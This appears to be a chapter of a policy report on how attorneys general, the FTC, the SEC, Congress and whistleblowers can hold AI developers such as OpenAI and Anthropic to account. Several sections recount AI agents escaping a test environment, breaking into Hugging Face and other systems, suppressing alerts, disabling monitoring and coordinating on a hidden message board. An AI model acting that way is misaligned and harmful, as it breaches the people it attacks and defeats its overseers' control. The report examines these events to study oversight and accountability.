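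A private trust usually has a few named beneficiaries, who will notice if the trustee cheats them and can sue. A charity serves a large and changing group, such as the sick or, in OpenAI's case, everyone. English law therefore made the Crown's attorney general responsible for suing on the public's behalf, and American states gave the same job to their own attorneys general.

California's attorney general can order a charity's directors to produce records and answer questions under oath without first proving wrongdoing. A charity incorporated in the state must also give the attorney general 20 days' notice before it sells substantially all its assets, but the attorney general usually has to sue to stop the sale. Nonprofit hospitals need the attorney general's written consent, which may come with conditions such as keeping an emergency room open. If the legislature extended the consent requirement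 to charities that control AI developers, California would have a veto over changes at OpenAI instead of the 21 days' notice it negotiated.

Even without a veto, an attorney general can win conditions by threatening to sue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and "secured concessions" on safety and charitable assets. Bonta had a strong position because OpenAI needed to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of SoftBank's money, so a lawsuit could have cost the company billions of dollars even if OpenAI eventually won.

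A court can also remove a charity's directors for dishonesty or serious abuse of their position. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights nonprofit. In 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misused its money, and a judge banned him from holding a paid position there for ten years. The case took four years, and LaPierre resigned before the trial. It also concerned personal spending, which is easier to prove than bad judgment about whether a model is safe. At OpenAI, Delaware's attorney general might be better placed to seek a director's removal, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation.

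These powers apply only where a charity is involved, so no attorney general can use them to demand records from Anthropic or Alphabet, or to object when their founders gain votes. States will supervise charities that receive stock from Anthropic's founders, but only as owners of that stock. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any Delaware company that abuses its powers, including Anthropic and Alphabet. But ending the legal existence of a company worth more than a trillion dollars is so extreme that the threat is hardly credible.

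The public depends on the attorney general's willingness to act. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* announced a petition from more than 50 organisations asking Bonta, the state's attorney general, to halt OpenAI's conversion. In May 2026, a coalition of similar size asked him to revisit the final deal because of trial evidence from Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Courts rarely order an attorney general to bring a case, so Bonta was free to refuse both requests.

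### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), and Hugging Face estimates they were inside its systems for two and a half days.

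Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during tests while assuring the public that it strictly controlled them. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack days later, and only because Hugging Face told it. The complaint also describes attacks on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI had privately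 told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Earlier incidents could matter most in court, because they bear on whether OpenAI had a warning. EconoTimes reports that the state accuses OpenAI's agents of uploading thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, in May and June. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for several days in May. If OpenAI knew about this at the time, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened in July. If it didn't know, the state can use that as evidence of poor monitoring.

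OpenAI reported in August that models had reached the internet despite its controls and had affected Hugging Face's systems. So the dispute is mostly about what OpenAI knew beforehand, whether its precautions were reasonable and whether it misled people about them.

Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can prove a practice fraudulent by showing that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI did not intend to. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. States first used it against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, and Bonta is applying it to unsafe tests that could put any computer connected to the internet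 at risk.

### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state also seeks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. With *n* violations, the largest penalty is

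$2,500 × *n*.

Whether the penalty is large enough to matter would therefore depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, and $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, which the trial judge had calculated by counting individual communications.

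Working out which profits OpenAI should give up would be harder. City & State PA (2026) reports that the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The state would have to show how much OpenAI gained by skipping precautions rather than by selling good models.

A court order could matter more than the money. A judge could require secure test environments, continuous monitoring and prompt reports of escapes, and could punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge appoint a receiver, someone who takes over property or operations under the court's supervision. Appointing a receiver would change who was in charge, but a judge would probably try milder orders first. Neither Boone nor EconoTimes reports that Bonta has asked for a receiver.

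OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to work with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives some support to the claim that the problem is common. It reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. But a practice can be careless even if it is common, and showing that other labs do the same is no defence to a charge of misleading the public.

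The lawsuit could also discourage companies from admitting problems. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers may now advise them to publish less. The best protection is to require companies to report incidents, as California's SB 53 does for some incidents, and to penalise them more heavily for concealing an incident than for reporting it.

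### Why Bonta did not sue over the restructuring agreement

Before the Hugging Face hack, California attorney general Rob Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI that required the company to put its mission first in safety decisions. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, a September 2026 article by the newsletter Shopifreaks, drew attention to the agreement after the attack. However, the title of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute.

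The most likely reason is that a breach of the agreement would be harder to prove. Bonta would need evidence that directors had considered profit in a safety decision or kept information from the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has allegedly answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Under consumer law, he can start from what the company told the public and what its agents did, without knowing what any director was thinking.

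The agreement would also give Bonta weaker remedies, because it sets no fines and gives the committee no express power to halt tests. It binds only OpenAI. Shopifreaks reports that Bonta told Politico he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state law. A ruling under the Unfair Competition Law would help him act against Anthropic, Google or any other developer that does business in California.

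Bonta may also have had a political reason. A suit over the agreement would have raised the question of whether he should have accepted it, which the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had been raising since before the attack. No evidence shows that this influenced him. But because of his choice, no court has tested OpenAI's promise to put its mission first.

Bonta could still enforce the agreement later. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so this case may produce the minutes and emails he would need. OpenAI would probably want any settlement to also cover claims under the agreement. If Bonta accepted that, he could lose his best chance to find out whether the company had followed the agreement.

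The attorney general's decision to sue the Foundation is awkward, because he is also responsible for protecting its charitable assets. Any penalty the Foundation paid would leave less for its charitable work. The court could avoid this by ordering the PBC to pay, since the PBC built and tested the models. The Foundation's shares would still lose some value, but so would the other investors' shares.

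### Investigations by other states

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general began a broader investigation of OpenAI. New York served a subpoena for documents on advertising, users' data, the treatment of children and older people, and company policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The subpoena also covered sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

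These subjects concern consumers more than superintelligence, but documents about how OpenAI tries to keep people using ChatGPT could also show how its managers weigh safety against growth. The investigation has support from both parties, since neither holds 42 of the offices, and the coalition is large enough that OpenAI could not end it by persuading a few officials.

The Florida Attorney General's Office had sued alone on 1 June, naming both the Foundation and the PBC, as California later did. Its ten claims include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to the National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026). Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. A judgment against Altman would not remove him from OpenAI, but personal liability could influence a chief executive more than a fine that shareholders pay.

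Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, in suits that included claims that it had coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. These cases are about a product already in use, so the states can point to particular victims. California's case over the tests is more unusual, and more relevant to systems that might do their worst damage before anyone sells them.

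In August, a separate coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday warned of the harm when companies release powerful systems without enough safeguards. A joint letter is quick to write and can attract publicity, but OpenAI may decline to answer it. OpenAI must comply with a valid subpoena, and if it refuses, a state can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

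### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed the two companies in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models.

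The FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices applies to Anthropic, despite its special structure, as it does to ordinary companies. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can seek an order to stop and fine the company heavily for breaking that order. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and make that committee's members harder to dismiss. The settlement limited the founder's power over a board he otherwise controlled. A similar order could protect a safety committee at any AI developer.

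A House committee is investigating Altman's business interests. It can subpoena documents and question witnesses in public, but it cannot fine anyone or make OpenAI remove a director. If a witness refuses to comply, the House can vote to hold that person in contempt, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. The committee's subpoenas lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next House will have to renew any that are still unanswered.

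Ten state attorneys general took their concerns about Altman's interests to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. The SEC can require a company to fully describe its chief executive's conflicts of interest and can stop the sale if the description is misleading, but it cannot reject a listing because of the conflicts themselves. Stan reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, so the SEC's staff can question its drafts before investors see them. OpenAI must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing shares.

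### What a listing adds

A listed company must describe its main risks and publish its results every quarter. It must also disclose most dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. If OpenAI were listed, this rule would cover its deals with companies that Altman partly owns, and the public could see the terms of contracts it now knows mainly from press reports. Anthropic already has to make such disclosures.

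A listed company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns the company's own systems, so it would apply more clearly to the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure than to the one on Hugging Face.

Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Investors who buy shares can also sue the company for their losses if the registration statement for the sale contains an important false statement, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

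Suppose Anthropic's filing had contained such a statement and its discovery cut the price from the $83 offer price to $41.50. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so

shares sold ≈ $81.3 billion / $83 ≈ 980 million

largest total claim ≈ 980 million × $41.50 ≈ $40.7 billion.

The company could reduce this amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Even a small fraction of $40.7 billion would far exceed the $1 million penalty that SB 53 allows for each violation. Investors could bring this claim without owning the $2 million of stock required to sue over the duty to balance.

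However, securities law punishes false statements but does not require a safe product. Anthropic's filing warned of catastrophe, so an investor would struggle to claim later that the company had hidden that risk. Courts tend to treat a promise to "take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone, but a false statement that the company monitors every test would be specific enough to support a claim. Companies therefore have a reason to make fewer specific promises, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

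The SEC can also affect who runs a company. In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take the carmaker Tesla private. Less than two months later he settled with the SEC and agreed to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years. Tesla agreed to add two independent directors. The same year, Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, settled fraud charges by giving up her voting control and accepting a ten-year ban from running a public company. Theranos was private, so the SEC can bring similar charges against OpenAI for misleading investors even while it is private.

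### How the tools compare

| Tool | Speed | Information gained | Power over who is in charge | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity supervision | Months to negotiate; years in court | The charity's records and sworn testimony | Can seek a director's removal or block a transfer of control | Depends on one or two elected officials |
| State consumer and nuisance suits | Months to file; often years to judgment | Company documents and sworn testimony | Mostly indirect, through court orders | Elected officials, but in many states |
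| FTC investigation | Months to years | Documents and testimony, mostly confidential | Can negotiate changes to a board | Answers increasingly to the president |
| Securities law | Regular disclosure; enforcement can take weeks or years | Public filings | Can seek bans on directors and executives | SEC leaders are presidential appointees, but investors can also sue |
| House inquiry | Weeks to call a hearing | Documents and public testimony | None | Majority party decides |

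Charity supervision gives officials the most direct power over who controls a developer, but only at OpenAI. Consumer law covers every company and is better for stopping a dangerous practice. A stock market listing may reveal more than any subpoena about who profits from a developer's contracts, because a listed company has to keep its disclosures up to date even if no official asks.

All these tools are slow compared with AI development. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a case of this size, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and had either just released its successor or was about to. A judge can grant an emergency order within days, but to prevent an accident, the state must know enough beforehand to justify one.

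Federal agencies have become more exposed to politics. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that officials may use their powers to punish a critic. The FTC may have good reasons to investigate Anthropic, but the company can fairly ask whether the agency would treat it the same way if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

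State attorneys general have political motives too, since a lawsuit against a famous company can help a campaign. But both a Republican, Florida's James Uthmeier, and a Democrat, Bonta, have sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance. Because each office is independent, a developer that wins over one still has to deal with the rest. Congress could change this by passing a law that overrides the states. A comprehensive AI bill is pending with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Its effect on state lawsuits would depend on whether it preserved general consumer law.

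### What a ruling in the California case would settle

OpenAI will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the nuisance claim. In 2024 a California judge let nuisance claims against social media companies go ahead, calling the doctrine a flexible way to deal with new kinds of harm. The law firm Debevoise objected in *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024) that many courts had refused to extend the doctrine so far. It cited a warning that an expanded doctrine would become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort".

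California's courts have been more willing than most to extend nuisance law. Ten cities and counties there won a nuisance case against lead paint makers by showing that the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI "knowingly" tested dangerous models. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement, and if the OpenAI case took as long, it would end in 2045.

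If the nuisance claim survives, developers will know that California can hold them responsible for dangerous tests as well as products they sell. If the state then wins at trial, the ruling will show how much care a court expects of a company whose models may attack other people's computers. A victory on the consumer claim alone would establish less about tests, but it would let a state enforce any developer's public description of its safeguards.

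A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts, though a published appeals court decision would bind trial courts throughout California. Such cases often settle, and in a settlement OpenAI might accept strict new rules without any court deciding whether the law required them. Even if Bonta won completely, the Foundation's right to appoint the PBC's directors would not change, and the court would not have to decide whether those directors had put the mission first.

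## What insiders and outside experts can bring to regulators

Officials can't write a useful subpoena unless they know what to ask for, and most of the people who know work for the company. The New York Times reported that months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

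The employees were right. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run the monitors that read its models' reasoning on the tests that led to the attack (Not For Private Gain, 2026). In October, OpenAI replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If California's attorney general had heard the same warning in the spring, his office could have asked about monitoring before the attack.

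### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left that spring without signing, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

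Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise. No regulator had acted by then, so press coverage and anger among OpenAI's staff probably explain the change.

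In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC about the agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff ask its permission before giving information to federal authorities and give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. Under an SEC rule, even a private company may not stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law. In 2023 the agency fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its exit agreements took away such rewards.

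OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports, and the SEC has not announced a penalty. Even a heavy fine would have helped only people with evidence of a securities violation, such as a lie to investors. If a company tells its investors the truth about a dangerous plan, its employees have nothing to report to the SEC.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter about this gap, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME covered it in Burga (2024), *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

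- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, explained why the public might never hear of a danger at one of these companies. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. The letter did not report any particular danger. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. A year later California's SB 53 gave some employees a version of the anonymous reporting process the signatories wanted, but not the protection they wanted for employees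 who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels fail.

### The court brief and the open letter

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). As insiders, they could describe how managers had used OpenAI's public charter. They wrote that OpenAI had recruited people by pointing to the nonprofit's control and had often told staff that this control was critical to the mission. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

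Less than two weeks after the brief, the coalition Not For Private Gain published the open letter that argued OpenAI's charity had no power to give up control. Page Hedley, a lawyer who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, was one of its organisers. He told the news agency AP, "Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created." Nine other former employees signed the letter, five of whom had also joined the court brief. The Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz signed the letter too.

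The coalition stayed separate from Musk. Hedley said some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit, while others were cynical about it because he ran a rival company. Two legal groups did much of the later work. Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI signed both the coalition's November 2025 assessment of the restructuring and its September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance.

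### The petition of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest statement by AI employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and has 1,171 signatures from employees of several AI companies. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of these, about a third, are from OpenAI.

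OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' petition, and its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan. At Meta, Zuckerberg attacked the idea of centralised control the same day, though the company's chief scientist had signed, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Some critics quoted in the article suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors.

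The petition is good evidence that many people who build these systems think the world may need to slow down. It would not help an investigator much, because it contains no confidential facts about any company's conduct. It also shows how much employees' willingness to speak out depends on their employer's attitude. In 2024, four OpenAI employees anonymously asked for a right to warn. Two years later, almost a hundred times as many signed a petition that management liked.

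### The former employee whom California quotes

The California Attorney General's complaint over Hugging Face says that "current and former employees" of OpenAI had noted a meaningful risk that AI would soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The sentence it quotes is identical to one in the personal statement that Christiano published on 9 September 2026, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He had left his job at OpenAI in 2021.

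If Christiano is the source, California is quoting a director of one of the two organisations it is suing. His statement is also a weaker accusation than the complaint makes it seem, because it is a respected expert's forecast about the whole industry, not testimony about what happened in OpenAI's tests. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

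The opening pages of the complaint rely mostly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed for those facts. A current employee could tell the state what managers knew about the more than 80 losses of control and what they decided to do. That is hard to learn from redacted answers to subpoenas.

### What outsiders can find by themselves

Experts without inside information can compare a company's promises with its public conduct. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for a model with that level of risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

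Looking for breaches in a company's published documents is cheap and safe, because nobody needs to leak anything. But it can only find breaches that show up in what the company chose to publish, and vague documents make them harder to find.

Experts can learn more if the company gives them access. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved and worked together. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its technical report. An investigation like this gives officials an account that the company did not write. But it depends on the company's permission and on employees willing to explain what the outsiders are looking at.

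### How much the coalition changed

OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control twelve days after Not For Private Gain published its letter. Comparing what the coalition wanted with what the attorneys general obtained in October 2025 is a better test of influence than the timing, which makes the letter look decisive.

| What the coalition wanted | What the restructuring agreements provide | Result |
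|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | The Foundation appoints all directors but no longer runs the business | Partly met |
| The mission comes before profit | Only in safety and security decisions | Partly met |
| The charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | The company adopts the charter, but not in its certificate of incorporation | Partly met |
| Most directors have no interest in the business | An independent majority, as judged by the company's own board | Partly met |
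| The nonprofit's board has its own staff and budget | The company supplies the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs | Partly met |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No such right | Not met |
| The nonprofit receives all profits above the caps | No caps; shares and a warrant instead | Not met |

The coalition won something on every point except the two where investors had most to gain. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission. It thanked former employees, other campaigners and the attorneys general for the improvement, and did not claim credit itself.

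Other causes could explain much of it. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* shows that the consumer group was already asking California to review OpenAI's nonprofit status in early 2024. Delaware's attorney general opened a review that October, six months before the coalition's letter, and California's attorney general asked OpenAI for information late that year. A larger group of charities and unions also petitioned California in April 2025, shortly before the letter, mainly to get a fair price for the nonprofit's assets.

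Musk may have influenced OpenAI less through his lawsuit than through the $97 billion bid for control that he led in February 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board to fend off a hostile takeover. OpenAI therefore had its own reason to let the nonprofit choose the company's directors two months before the coalition wrote. The nonprofit's right to choose directors is the best-known part of the final agreement, and the coalition probably deserves little credit for it.

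The coalition has a better claim to credit for the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. In May 2025 it proposed to the attorneys general that the company's certificate of incorporation put the mission first, and they later required this for safety and security decisions. Neither a takeover bid nor a campaign for a fair price gave anyone a reason to want such a rule. The attorneys general's own lawyers might have thought of it anyway, but the coalition had already supplied the argument for it and a way to implement it.

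The coalition may also have helped to save the charter. When the open letter appeared, Anish Tondwalkar, a former OpenAI engineer, publicly stressed the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. An attorney in Delaware's office later described the charter as "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition probably influenced the details, but this is unproven because nobody has published a record of who proposed which term.

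Since the restructuring, the coalition has done work that the attorneys general might otherwise have had to do. In November 2025 it listed five signs that would show OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously, including an independent chief executive for the nonprofit and proper staff for the safety committee. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had clearly shown one, by adding a new director with relevant expertise.

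### The three dismissals

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition adopted.

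OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called their conduct a "breach of trust". Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. An employer can't check what its staff sent in messages it can't read, so OpenAI had some reason to worry, especially during a sensitive investigation.

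The researchers told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken. In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, they gave a separate answer for each case:

- Korbak said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.
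- Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He said that he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it, that the company's technical staff had failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

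They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Balesni and OpenAI agree that he shared documents with outsiders and that working with outside safety groups is useful. They disagree about what was confidential and who had permission to share it. The written rules of that month, the documents and the managers' replies would settle most of this, but the public has seen none of them. Until OpenAI publishes them or a court obtains them, it isn't possible to say who is right.

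Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported that campaigners described the three dismissed researchers as whistleblowers as soon as the news broke. The researchers instead said that talking to outside experts had been part of their jobs. If they are right, firing them could do more damage than firing an ordinary leaker, because colleagues who do the same work can't tell what is still allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside groups, which would help the company as much as its staff.

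The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked for answers by 13 November to eleven sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

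The members also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring. The omission shows what regulators can miss when they depend on a company's own answers. Members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas, so OpenAI could decide how much to tell them.

### What whistleblower law protects

American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, mostly of employees who report that someone has broken the law. California's general statute protects employees who report information only if they reasonably believe it reveals a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong.

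This makes sense in industries where legislators have already banned the worst dangers. A worker who reports a leaking tank at a chemical plant can usually point to a rule that the leak breaks. AI law has few such rules. No American law forbids a company from training a model whose reasoning people cannot read, so an employee who reports such a plan is reporting something dangerous but legal.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the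 problem.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, tell them each month what is happening with their report, and summarise the reports for company officers and directors every quarter. Zico Kolter, as chair of OpenAI's safety committee, should see its summaries too.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most engineers. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate tests talking to each other on an improvised message board, but did not understand what it meant. A member of such a team who had understood and reported it might have had no protection under SB 53, depending on their job description.

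The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people but applies a different test, which is whether they report a possible breach of certain EU laws. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work. The AI Act has been one of those laws since August 2026. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a serious danger will often be a possible breach as well. In some cases the directive also protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

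The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025, and someone in San Francisco can use it. But protection against dismissal comes from the employment laws of EU countries, which would rarely help a person employed in California.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell the government, Congress or people inside their company about a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. It would let them recover double their lost pay and bar companies from making them sign these rights away. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

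### A legal training run that a researcher thinks is unsafe

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco tests models for dangerous abilities. The company plans a training run that would make its next model cheaper to use but leave the model's reasoning unreadable. The researcher thinks the model could escape control and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company is following its published safety framework, so the run is legal.

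| Whom the researcher tells | California's general law | SB 53 | EU law, if the job were in the EU | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Not protected | Protected | Protected if the run may breach the AI Act | Protected |
| A government authority | Not protected | Protected | Protected if the run may breach the AI Act | Protected |
| An outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected | Not protected |
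| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Only in limited cases, and only for a possible breach | Not protected |

Under SB 53, the researcher would first have to show that the danger was specific. Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophe within a year would not be enough, because it concerns the whole industry. Test results suggesting that this model had learned to hide its plans would be much better evidence. The law requires a "material" risk but gives no percentage, and courts have not yet said how likely a catastrophe must be.

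If the company then fired the researcher, the researcher would have to prove that the report contributed to the decision. The company could still win by showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway for another reason. A judge could order the company to reinstate the researcher while the case went on, and the company would have to pay the researcher's legal fees if it lost.

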